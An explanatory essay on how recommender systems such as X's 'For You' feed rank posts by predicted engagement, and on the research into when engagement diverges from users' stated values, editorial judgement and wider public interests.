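# How recommender system designers resolve conflicts between engagement and curatorial or user values

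## How recommenders rank, and where engagement and judgement collide

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user from a collection too large to browse. The items may be posts, songs, videos, news articles or goods in a shop. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) gives the Facebook News Feed, the Twitter timeline, Google News and the YouTube homepage as examples. Unlike a search engine, a recommender usually works without a query. This matters a good deal for news because, as Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, people cannot search for events they do not yet know about.

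A recommender ranks items by giving each one a score. On most large platforms, that score is mainly a forecast of what the user will do next, such as click, watch, like or reply. The forecasts are often accurate, and people often like the result. But ranking this way can also favour items that an editor would have left out, that the user later regrets spending time on, or that affect people who never opened the app. Designers have to decide what to do in those cases.

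### One post on its way to a screen

Google's *Recommendation systems overview* divides recommendation into three stages: candidate generation, ranking (which Google calls "scoring") and re-ranking. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) adds an earlier stage, moderation, in which a platform removes items that break its rules. The social network X, formerly Twitter, publishes code for its "For You" feed, and the description released with it in May (X, 2026) is detailed enough to trace a single post through the system. Suppose a local newspaper posts a report on the town's school budget, and a user named Maria opens the app an hour later.

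Candidate generation cuts the collection down to a size that a slower model can handle. Google says YouTube narrows billions of videos to hundreds or thousands this way. On X, if Maria follows the newspaper, its post comes from a store of recent posts by accounts she follows. Otherwise, a similarity search has to find it. One neural network converts Maria's history of likes, replies and shares into a list of numbers, and another converts each post into a list of the same length. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and keeps the posts with the highest totals. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts Maria has already seen, and posts from accounts she has blocked or with words she has muted. If a report is not retrieved or is filtered out, it never receives a score, so later adjustments to the ranking cannot bring it back.

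In the ranking stage a larger model estimates how likely Maria is to take each of fifteen actions on the post. Most are favourable, like replying or lingering over it; a few are not, like muting the author or reporting the post. The ranking score is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a report to the moderators −100. The model gives the budget story a 4% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and no chance of a report, so it scores 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14. An angry post about the same budget has a 6% chance of a like, a 4% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report. It scores 0.06 + 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.36 and ranks above the newspaper's story despite the heavy penalty for reports.

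Re-ranking changes the order of posts to improve the list as a whole. X's model scores each candidate post independently, so a post's score cannot reflect the four posts on the same subject just above it. *Beyond Engagement*, a paper from Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, gives the example of a naive news ranker that might fill all ten top places with stories about Donald Trump, each of them worth reading. X therefore lowers the scores of further posts by the same author, sorts the posts, keeps the top of the list and runs a last check for spam and violent material. Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, reported that a further release in August 2026 included the code of the filters for problematic posts. According to Meta, Facebook's feed similarly avoids showing several posts in a row from one Page or group, and mixes in recommended posts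 and advertisements only after scoring the posts from a user's own connections.

### Five terms

Engagement is behaviour towards an item that a platform records in normal use and takes as a sign of value, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and watch time. Someone who watches a cooking video to the end and then shares it has engaged with it twice. Retention is whether users come back to the service as a whole over days, weeks or months. Companies commonly track it by counting daily active users.

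Curation is selection by people who judge what is worth showing, such as a bookseller choosing books for the front table or someone making a playlist.

A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked, and a revealed preference is what others infer they want from their behaviour. A commuter might tell friends she wants to read more foreign news, then open three celebrity stories on the bus. It isn't obvious which preference to believe, because she may have wanted to impress her friends, or she may have been tired on the bus.

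### Why companies rank by predicted engagement

The earliest recommenders relied on ratings. GroupLens, built in the mid-1990s for the discussion forum Usenet, let readers rate posts with a single keystroke, and Netflix later collected star ratings. But as Partnership on AI recounts, it proved hard to get people to rate everything they read or watched. Designers turned to clicks and purchases, and by the mid-2000s Google News was choosing stories from each reader's click history. Ranking by clicks, however, rewarded tempting thumbnails regardless of the content behind them. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) reports that when YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising watch time in 2012, clicks fell at first but retention rose in the long run. X is still moving in the same direction. In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*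 reported that the company was developing models to better predict viewing time and completed reading. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* presented this as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies. The change is one of emphasis, since X's May code already predicted lingering.

Behavioural data appealed to designers because there was so much of it. Every session produces thousands of data points without any effort from the user, and each arrives within seconds of the recommendation, so engineers can check a prediction almost immediately. Much of the prediction is also fairly simple. Tom Cunningham, writing for the Integrity Institute, a professional body for people who work on platform safety, says the best predictors are often just the user's past rate of engagement with similar items and other users' rate of engagement with the item being ranked. Judging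 quality is more open-ended, and it is harder to know whether one has done it well.

The commercial argument for ranked feeds is that they bring people back. Cunningham reports that in experiments, users with engagement-ranked feeds typically have 1% to 9% more daily activity in the long run and spend 10% to 99% more time than users with chronological feeds, which put the newest posts first. Published studies point in the same direction. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election, and their time and activity fell substantially. Cunningham puts the fall in time at 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

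*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week experiment on X, run in 2023 without the company's cooperation. About 1,200 participants had been using the chronological feed. Of those switched to the ranked feed, 82% said they used X no less than before, compared with 77% of those who kept the chronological feed. Switching people from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on that answer.

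The published studies measured time, activity and self-reported use, so the figures for daily return rest on Cunningham's summary of companies' own tests. Beating a chronological feed shows that ranking is better than not ranking, but not that predicted engagement is the better thing to rank by, especially since the ranked feeds in these comparisons also had rules against low-quality material.

Cunningham argues that executives care about retention far more than about clicks. Most listed platforms report the number of active users each quarter, and he knows of none that reports total engagement. He says executives would give up a good deal of engagement for more daily users, and some daily users now for more later. This priority is easy to miss from outside because most ranking changes move retention and engagement in the same direction, and because individual teams often have targets for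 short-term engagement, which is easier to measure. He allows one exception, which is that companies will accept a very small loss of retention in an experiment if engagement rises enough, because a like or a reply makes the service more rewarding for the person who receives it.

A group of writers that includes Instagram policy staff objected in Lawfare that ranking systems also use survey answers, freshness and other signals, and that a company that wants to last has to look beyond engagement. Cunningham's account already allows for this, since he describes hundreds of adjustments around a core of predicted engagement. Meta's public list of its most used prediction models is consistent with his description. The group Meta describes as most used consists largely of predictions of clicks, shares, comments and viewing time. A survey-trained prediction of whether the user will find a post "worth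 your time" is in a lower group.

### Three conflicts

Engagement can conflict with what the same user wants on reflection. A click records how an item looked before the user had tried it. If shops sold apples by appearance alone, Cunningham writes, we would get good-looking apples with little flavour. This hardly matters for jokes and photographs, where the first impression is most of the value, but it matters a lot for factual claims. If honest publishers pick their most clickable headlines from the true ones, and dishonest publishers pick from all possible headlines, the most clickable headlines will be false more often than the average headline. Readers grow somewhat suspicious, but they keep clicking because intriguing headlines are sometimes true.

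The evidence that engaging material is worse than average is suggestive but not conclusive. A Facebook data scientist found in 2019 that posts with low internal quality scores had higher predicted engagement. Cunningham warns that ranking itself can create such a pattern. If the system penalises poor posts, users see only the poor posts that are engaging enough to overcome the penalty. Quality and engagement will then look opposed among the posts users see, even if they are unrelated in the full pool.

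Engagement can also conflict with an editor's judgement. Gauthier and colleagues recorded the first hundred posts that participants would see in each of X's two feeds. News organisations supplied about 27% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the ranked one, a fall of 58% by their estimate, while the share from entertainment accounts rose. The average post in the ranked feed had about 13,000 likes, against fewer than 3,000 in the chronological feed. Some of the drop in news is probably dilution, since the ranked feed adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Even so, an editor who thought the school budget mattered would not have ranked a story about it lower because it had few likes. Partnership on AI reports that engagement also dominates recommendations in practice at public-interest organisations, including the BBC.

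Algorithmic ranking does not always go against editorial standards, though. When Guess and colleagues replaced it with newest-first order, which applies no editorial judgement either, the amount of untrustworthy content rose on both Facebook and Instagram, and uncivil content fell only on Facebook.

Engagement can also conflict with the interests of people other than the user. Stray and colleagues count creators, the platform and even non-users among a recommender's stakeholders, meaning those its design affects. Creators lose when a system rewards copies of their work. Cunningham thinks Facebook drove good creators to YouTube, TikTok and other services partly by letting copied posts spread. Meta now predicts, among many other things, whether a user's response to a Page's post will encourage the Page's administrator to share more posts that the user would value.

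The X experiment is again the best evidence of effects on the wider public. People who switched to the ranked feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably. They also followed more conservative activists. Their party allegiance and hostility to the other side did not change. Switching the algorithm off reversed none of the shifts, perhaps because people kept the accounts they had started to follow. That may also be why Guess and colleagues, who only switched algorithms off, found no significant change in political attitudes. Whether such a shift is a harm depends on one's politics, but it affects people who don't use X, at least through elections. A team that measured only engagement would have missed this effect and judged the product a success.

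### Bad measurement and real disagreement

Some of these conflicts come from poor measurement. They would disappear if designers knew exactly what each item would do for each user and for everyone else, because all the parties would then agree on how to rank the items. If the parties would still disagree, they have a conflict of values, which more data can't resolve.

Clickbait results mostly from a measurement failure. Early news recommenders treated a click on a headline as proof that the reader valued the article, and Partnership on AI says clickbait exists entirely in the gap between clicks and value. Readers don't want it, and a company that depends on retention shouldn't either. YouTube's 2012 change helped both users and the company. Facebook likewise gives a lower rank to posts that beg for likes and headlines that withhold the key fact, and Cunningham says that in most such cases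 experiments confirmed that long-run retention rose.

Cunningham's main example of a value conflict is "sensitive content": nudity, abuse, hate speech and fiercely partisan politics. It often draws more engagement than average, demoting it often hurts retention, and users surveyed about it respond more favourably than platforms had hoped. All three measures can therefore favour showing it, but companies still demote it, partly from a sense of duty and partly because advertisers, regulators and the press object. Moderation often accounts for around 5% of their total costs. More accurate surveys would measure how many users disagree with these decisions, but wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

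The same thing can happen with a single user and no third party. Stray and colleagues ask what a platform should do if it can infer that someone has an eating disorder, that person asks for dieting videos, and research indicates that such videos make the disorder worse. Better prediction makes this question more pressing, and answering it means choosing between the person's control over the feed and the person's health.

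Cunningham's appendix describes the distinction geometrically. Each feed a platform could show is a point on a graph, with average engagement on one axis and average quality on the other. The outer edge of these points is the Pareto frontier, where more of one means less of the other. If engaging items also tend to be good, the frontier covers a narrow range of outcomes and the choice of weights matters little, but the weights change outcomes a great deal when engagement and quality are opposed. A better classifier, such as one that more reliably separates scams from honest offers, moves the frontier outward, so the platform can have more of both. The platform still has to choose a point on the new frontier, and the classifier doesn't determine how much engagement a unit of quality is worth.

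Most disputes contain some of each. False news disappoints readers who wanted the truth, and a better classifier helps with that. But false news also often flatters the political prejudices of people who are glad to see it. Companies have a motive to treat the whole dispute as a measurement problem, because they want less of this material without appearing to judge it. Cunningham describes platforms testing several wordings of a survey question and keeping the one whose answers best match their internal measures of quality and sensitivity, which is how users come to be asked whether a post is "good for the world". The company can then present its own standard as what users prefer.

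## Finding out whether engagement departs from what users want

Platforms record nearly everything users do but have very little data on whether users were glad they did it. If people spend more time in a feed after a ranking change, the feed may have become better or harder to stop using, and the session logs can look the same in both cases. To tell which happened, a designer needs an explanation of how people can keep watching without wanting to, and evidence beyond their viewing behavior.

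### How more time can mean less value

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, start with the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl held salad, the host could refill it without worrying. The platform in their model aims only to make its users happy, so any failure comes from mistaking behaviour for preference, not from the pursuit of profit.

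The user in the model has two selves. The reflective self looks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. When an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves straight on to the next one and the reflective self has no say. When it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. Four numbers describe the situation:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as she still wants something from the session.
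- W is what she would get from spending the same time elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each item, that she still has a use for another. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "span".
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which they call "moreishness".

A session then has two parts. In the first, the user still gets something out of each item. This part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. After that the reflective self has had enough, but she can't leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. The second part lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of them costs her W, because she gets nothing from it and could be doing something else. Adding the parts together gives:

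net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose an item is worth 2, the same time spent elsewhere is worth 1, and q is 0.8. The user wants five items on average and gains 1 from each. The table shows what happens as the platform picks content that appeals more and more to the impulsive self and changes nothing else.

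| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 (five sixths) | 10 | 0 |
| Higher | 0 | 0 (she stays away) |

A team that tracks session length would see each step down the table as progress, until the user suddenly quits. This fits the familiar pattern of people who announce that they are deleting their accounts after being among the platform's heaviest users.

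Now suppose the platform instead leaves p at zero and finds content that holds the user's real interest for longer, raising q from 0.8 to eight ninths. She again consumes nine items, but her net value is 9 instead of 1. Session length alone can't distinguish this case from the third row of the table.

Content that pulls people along is often more enjoyable as well, so moreish content isn't necessarily bad for users. If the value of an item in the example rises with its moreishness, so that v = 2 + p, the user does best when p is about 0.55. She then consumes about 6.2 items and gains 6.5, more than she would from content with no pull. Engagement is a good guide to her gain only up to that point. A platform that maximises session length would raise p to about 0.9, where she consumes more than 14 items and gains nothing.

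Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content in their model can differ from the best content for the user for only two reasons. The engaging content may be more moreish, or it may hold the user's real interest for longer while giving her less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. They also prove that if nothing on offer is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising engagement gives users nearly the best result available. A platform in that position can rely on its behavioural data.

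### Signs in a platform's own data

A designer can't observe p or q directly, but the model implies that surveys and session lengths can provide indirect evidence of them. Platforms collect far fewer survey answers than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using the answers to decide how far to trust the clicks. The team can rely on engagement if ranking changes that raised it also tended to raise reported satisfaction, but should rely on it less if satisfaction tended to fall. Satisfaction that rises with session length and then declines suggests content that is valuable but also hard to leave.

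A survey can also ask how much time people want to spend on the service, and the team can compare the answers with the time they actually spend. In the third row of the table, the user wanted five items and consumed nine, and the four extra items are a direct measure of moreishness. Eliminating this "regretful use" would be a poor goal, though, because it would also be zero if users never opened the app. And in the case where moreish content was also more enjoyable, the best outcome for the user included some regret.

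Visitor numbers are useful evidence because the reflective self decides whether to visit. People with better alternatives leave first. So if a change reduces the number of visitors but lengthens sessions among those who remain, that suggests junk food. This gives some support to the executives who, according to Cunningham, care more about retention than clicks. But retention can be a late warning. The user in the table keeps coming back until p reaches five sixths, by which time she no longer gains anything from the service.

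Changes to the interface can also serve as tests. A suggested break gives the reflective self a chance to take over, and users who were merely hooked will leave, so many departures right after breaks suggest moreish content. (A clumsy interruption might also drive out contented users, which the model doesn't account for.) Autoplay has the opposite effect. If switching it on increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish, and the ranking could treat watch time differently for the two.

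This is all theory, and Kleinberg and colleagues present no data from a platform. In their model, users correctly judge the average value of a visit and never develop habits, and the mix of content stays the same throughout a session. Their users also don't deliberately change their behaviour to influence the ranking, as real users sometimes do. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes a person who opens a music service at work to hear something calm. Autoplay chooses the music after the first selection, and the platform has a reason to play other music if it prolongs the session. The listener can steer the system back towards calm music only by engaging less often with the other music, even when it appeals. A designer who treated the resulting history as a simple record of the listener's taste would therefore misread it.

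### What outside audits have found

Researchers outside a platform can't see its session logs or add breaks to its feed, but they can ask volunteers to install a browser extension that copies the feed. They can then compare this ranked feed with a baseline, usually the newest posts from the accounts a person follows. If the ranked feed is angrier, the person's choice of accounts can't fully explain the difference. The ranking may still match what people want, because they may prefer the angrier posts from those accounts.

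Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested that explanation by asking users about each tweet they were shown. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. They collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked timeline and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw these tweets in random order. They rated the emotions the author expressed and the emotions they felt themselves, and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like this one. For political tweets, they also judged the author's leaning, whether the author was hostile to an opposing political group, and how the tweet made them feel about each side.

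The table gives the main differences in units of standard deviation, a measure of how much ratings typically vary. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Outcome | Ranked timeline compared with newest-first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
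| Reader's feeling about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Milli and colleagues found that readers reported more of every emotion with the ranked timeline, and that anger rose more (+0.27) than happiness (+0.12). The researchers had expected the timeline to leave people happier and less angry, since a platform that wants users to return should want them in a good mood. The pattern was similar when the language model GPT-4 judged the tweets in place of the readers.

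The last two rows bear most directly on the gap between what users engage with and what they say they want. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time with the ranked timeline, so their behaviour indicated that they preferred it. When asked, they barely preferred its tweets overall, and they liked its political tweets less than those they would have seen in a simple list of the newest tweets. An auditor who looked only at the average tweet would have found stated and revealed preferences in mild agreement and missed the gap in political tweets.

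The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and the audit covered only one point in time. The ranked timeline also influences whom people follow over the years, so the baseline is not fully independent of ranking. But a separate audit from about the same time, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023), supports the same conclusion. It found that about 2.2% of tweets from the accounts its participants followed contained insults, threats or obscenities, and that the proportion in the participants' timelines was 49% higher. Across the platform, such tweets drew more than twice as many replies and likes per view as other tweets.

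When people are asked about individual tweets, their answers may depend as much on the joke or the photograph as on their values. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, therefore started from people's general values, using psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition, dominance and hedonism. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 active X users in the United States, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, and had them state their own values. A browser extension collected each person's "For You" feed and the posts from accounts they followed. A language model trained on human ratings then scored how strongly each post expressed each value.

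The researchers used these scores to estimate which values made a followed account's post more likely to appear in the "For You" feed. Posts that expressed conformity, security and tradition were more likely to appear, while posts about caring for others or protecting nature were less likely. The researchers then compared these effects with each user's own priorities using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and 0 when they are unrelated.

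Posts from accounts people chose to follow matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30 and no difference between Democrats and Republicans. The values the ranking favoured correlated slightly negatively with users' own (−0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans). Participants of both parties believed the algorithm was slightly in line with their values on balance, so asking users whether a feed suits them would have missed the problem. A preregistered replication found correlations of −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans. The evidence for a party difference is therefore stronger than the evidence that the feed works against everyone's values, and all of these correlations are weak.

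To explain the mismatch, Epstein and colleagues looked at what participants did in the 24 hours after the feed was collected. Likes and reposts correlated positively with people's values in both parties, at 0.25 for likes and 0.41 for reposts among Democrats, and 0.22 and 0.28 among Republicans. Replies had almost no correlation with values (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). People often reply to object. Replies made up only 6.8% of recorded engagement, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A user who argues with a post she dislikes may therefore lead the system to show her more posts like it, which can prompt more such replies.

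This is a plausible account of how the angry post about the school budget overtook the newspaper's report, but there is little evidence for it. The engagement data consist of 961 events from 149 people, which would mean only about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say that a causal test is still to come. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university's own account of the study, overstates the findings when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, since the figures for likes and reposts show the opposite.

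Some support has come from the company. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, confirmed that the ranking had once favoured replies and called the reply predictor the largest cause of "ragebait". Bier said X had begun a month earlier to give predicted replies 15 times more weight when the post came from a friend, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Nobody outside X has published a check of that reduction. If it is accurate, much of the gap between engagement and what users want came from a single prediction that counted a quarrel with a stranger the same as a chat with a friend.

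### What people choose when they have time to think

If users say they don't want angry political posts, a designer might rank posts by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this. They scored roughly twenty tweets for each person, giving a tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and kept the top ten. These tweets were happier, less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those in Twitter's ranked timeline.

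However, the timeline ranked by stated preference was less hostile almost entirely because it removed tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before, and the new timeline did not improve how readers felt about the two sides compared with Twitter's. Ranking by stated preference might therefore show users more of what they already believe.

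There are two reasons not to take this as settled. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and engagement ranking had selected half of them. Readers might have welcomed a civil tweet from the other side if the pool had contained one. Also, when the researchers broke ties between equally scored tweets by putting the less hostile one first, instead of choosing at random, hostile content fell sharply without any increase in one-sided exposure. The finding may also be specific to politics. Milli and colleagues cite work on Facebook by Agan and colleagues in which ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group.

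In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) found less sign of an echo chamber when they gave people more time and a different task. The participants, Americans aged 18 to 24 who got news from social media, first had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react instinctively. They then saw eight different posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them according to how much of each type they wanted in an ideal feed. The posts ranged from fact-checks and science articles to conspiracy theories and fiercely partisan pages.

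In the first task, participants engaged with poor sources about as much as with good ones. In the second, they gave significantly more coins to the good ones. One participant recalled liking a single conspiracy post and then getting many more that they didn't want. But the study can't show how common this gap between engagement and preference is. Its final sample was 20 people, and Kim and colleagues had excluded the four who showed no gap because they wanted to interview people who had one. Their test for a gap was also loose. It counted anyone who engaged with a low-quality post and then gave that type one coin or none, but splitting ten coins evenly over eight posts gives each only 1.25, so a person who gave one coin to partisan news had hardly rejected it.

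Kim and colleagues learned more when they then asked each participant to act as the designer. Participants chose one of three fictional users (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative), said which values should guide that person's feed, and then ordered 15 posts, discarding any they thought unsuitable. Eleven of the 20 mentioned accuracy and trustworthy sources, while only five mentioned entertainment. Many wanted balance, and one put Fox News and CNN next to each other so that the user would not get a constant stream of one kind of content. Another hesitated over a post that seemed accurate but likely to set the parties against each other.

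Kim and colleagues then showed them the same posts in order of the likes and other reactions they had originally received on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled this order less than randomly shuffled feeds did, with more reliable sources near the top and a similar mix of left and right. The mix is weaker evidence against echo chambers than it looks, because the researchers had included posts from both sides and because participants were choosing for a fictional 18-year-old, and it is easier to choose a balanced feed for someone else than for oneself.

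Four participants produced something close to an engagement ranking. Two did so deliberately because they were playing the role of a company that wants people to stay. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know the outlets well enough to build one, so they chose whatever was eye-catching. This matters for ranking by stated preference, since a person can sincerely want reliable news and still be unable to identify it.

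Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) have since let people choose how much weight each value got in their own feeds, and the resulting order again differed substantially from engagement ranking. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds built on values could become "value echo chambers", though he guessed that many people care about seeing a range of views.

### Whether to believe words or behaviour

A long-standing objection to such findings is that people's choices are better evidence of what they want than their statements. Stafford's *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice* contrasts the music a person claims to like with the record of what they play. People say they would pay more for healthy food and then order the cheap burger, or say they want independent bookshops and then buy their books online. Economists have usually trusted purchases over statements, because statements may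 fail to predict what people do and respondents may tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear. On this view, Milli's participants were describing the Twitter users they would like to be, and the ranked timeline matched their actual preferences better than their answers did.

Long-run behaviour is the best evidence for this view. The experiments that Cunningham summarises show people returning to engagement-ranked feeds more often over long periods, which is harder to explain as a momentary lapse than a single click on a bad headline. A large field experiment on shopping by Donnelly and colleagues, described in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), also supports this view. Personalised rankings left consumers substantially better off than a common list of bestsellers, although the gains were uneven.

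Neither comparison tested engagement ranking against a feed that also used what users say they want. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a user may keep returning to a service that wastes most of her time, as long as a visit is worth even slightly more to her than staying away.

Misreporting is a serious concern, but people who want to look good should err in one direction, by overstating their taste for worthy, balanced material. That may well have happened in the young adults' study. Kim and colleagues used fictional users partly to reduce the pressure, but people may still give respectable answers when asked what a good feed would contain for somebody else. This explanation fits the Twitter audit less well, because participants there asked, in effect, for fewer tweets from their opponents, which would not make them look open-minded. Their answers may still have been careless after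 twenty rounds of the same questions, though the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks.

Users' statements can also be tested against their behavior, the standard on which the objection is based. Milli and colleagues report on a workshop of 18 experts from seven platforms, who agreed that using survey answers about individual items in the ranking can improve retention. If respondents were only posing, a feed that used their answers should have driven them away. The experts' agreement rests on company experiments that outsiders can't inspect, and "can improve" is consistent with many cases in which retention didn't improve. Still, their agreement suggests that survey answers contain information that clicks don't.

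Comparing what users say with what they do also hides differences between behaviours. In the X study, following, liking and reposting all agreed to some degree with people's stated values, but replying did not. The first three are closer to deliberate choices about what to keep or pass on, while a reply can be a reflex. One person's behaviour can also reveal conflicting preferences, as when someone sets a time limit on an app in the morning and ignores it that night. Kleinberg and colleagues make use of this when they propose tracking how many people add breaks to their own feeds. If that number rises as engagement rises, the platform has evidence of a gap between engagement and what users want, without having to survey them.

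Designers can usually decide how far to rely on surveys or engagement logs for each type of content. Engagement is a reasonable guide where it agrees with deliberate actions and survey answers, as it roughly did for most tweets in the 2023 audit. The available evidence most clearly supports trusting survey answers over engagement for political posts and angry replies, so a team has good reason to give engagement less weight there, even if total engagement falls.

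No measurement can show that the preferences a user holds on reflection should take priority over the ones she acts on. Kleinberg and colleagues' model assumes that the reflective preferences are her real ones. The commuter who reads celebrity stories on the bus might reply that she enjoys them, and that this interest is as much a part of her as the foreign news she talks about at dinner. *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022), from CHAI, a research centre on human-compatible AI, summarises an argument that watching people's choices can tell us neither what they want nor what is best for them. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, challenge the idea that satisfying users' estimated preferences is what justifies recommender systems. Stated preferences can also change. One of the young participants noticed while building a feed that a person may feel liberal on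 some days and something else on others, so designers need to ask again even when users answer honestly.

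## Deciding whose values the system should serve

A team that surveys only its users about their feeds has already decided that only users' opinions count. A user may be happy with a feed that never shows her a story about a local school's budget, but the reporter who wrote it might object, and so might neighbours whose children attend the school. A measure of user satisfaction leaves them out. So a team has to choose which people and which values count before it can choose a metric, and somebody needs the authority to make that choice.

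### Values that collide in one product

Stray and colleagues, who include academics and staff of Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC, drew up a list of values a recommender might serve. They define a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life. They started with values from a survey of policy documents on AI ethics, a large BBC research project with its users, and two lists from the engineering association IEEE. They then added ideas from virtue ethics, feminist ethics and African philosophical traditions that stress the bonds between people, as well as known problems such as polarisation. About 40 members of Partnership on AI rated how much each value mattered for one type of recommender, such as social media or news, and discussed the list in small groups. The values fall under five themes: usefulness, well-being, legal and human rights, public discourse, and safety.

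Stray and colleagues don't present the list of values as universal. Professionals did most of the choosing, and ordinary users had a say mainly through the BBC's research. The list is still more useful than a list of harms would be. A rule against promoting false news removes some stories, but it doesn't determine how a news recommender should rank the thousands of true ones.

Many of the values conflict. Free expression conflicts with safety when some users' posts make others feel threatened. Privacy can conflict with usefulness even when only one person is involved. Suppose a video service could infer from a woman's viewing that she may have a particular disease. Early information might help her, but the service would have to infer something she may have wanted to keep private. More accurate inference wouldn't resolve the conflict, because it would be both more useful and more intrusive.

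A recommender can also serve one value while undermining another that sounds similar. Stray and colleagues use "control" for a person's power over what the recommender shows her, and "agency" for her power over the rest of her life, such as her education or job search. A student who can adjust her video feed exactly as she likes has plenty of control, but she has less agency if the feed keeps her from studying.

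Some values, such as privacy, transparency and control, matter mostly because they serve the more basic principles of respect for autonomy, doing good, and justice, which Stray and colleagues take from medical ethics. When values conflict, a team can therefore ask what each was supposed to achieve in its product, and may find that one of them achieves little there.

### What designers and users mean by the same words

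Agreeing on a list of values doesn't settle much if people understand its terms differently. For *Practitioners Versus Users* (2022), Chen, Piao and colleagues interviewed 20 users of Chinese platforms that recommend restaurants and other local services, and 10 people who build the recommender at one of those platforms (six algorithm engineers, two product managers and two software architects). The researchers took candidate values from earlier studies and two focus groups, then dropped control and autonomy because interviewees said little about them, leaving five values.

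| Value | Practitioners | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation quality | Put accuracy first and measure it with numbers | Judge by experience and want more variety |
| Privacy | Use data with permission and remove identities | Divided, with some objecting to being profiled at all |
| Transparency | Want to explain the system in general | Want explanations mainly when something goes wrong |
| Fairness | Look at the platform as a whole | Look at how it treats them personally |
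| Trustworthiness | Have taken many steps to earn trust | Lose trust over a single weak point, such as dubious ratings |

The engineers and users both cared about recommendation quality but judged it differently. The engineers relied on click and purchase rates for the final decision on a new model, and one said accuracy mattered because it "directly relates to commercial benefits". Several users said they already knew their favourites and wanted something else. One complained that personalisation "only leads me to eat what I have eaten". The engineers had tried to add variety with rules, such as requiring the top ten items to come from at least three categories. This met their own definition of diversity but not that of some users, who found the lists messy because unfamiliar categories appeared for no reason they could see.

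The averages that practitioners used also hid the fact that some mistakes are worse than others. One user said she would ignore most dishes that didn't interest her, but that one particular food would make her feel too sick to eat anything. A click rate counts both kinds of dish the same way, as items that weren't clicked.

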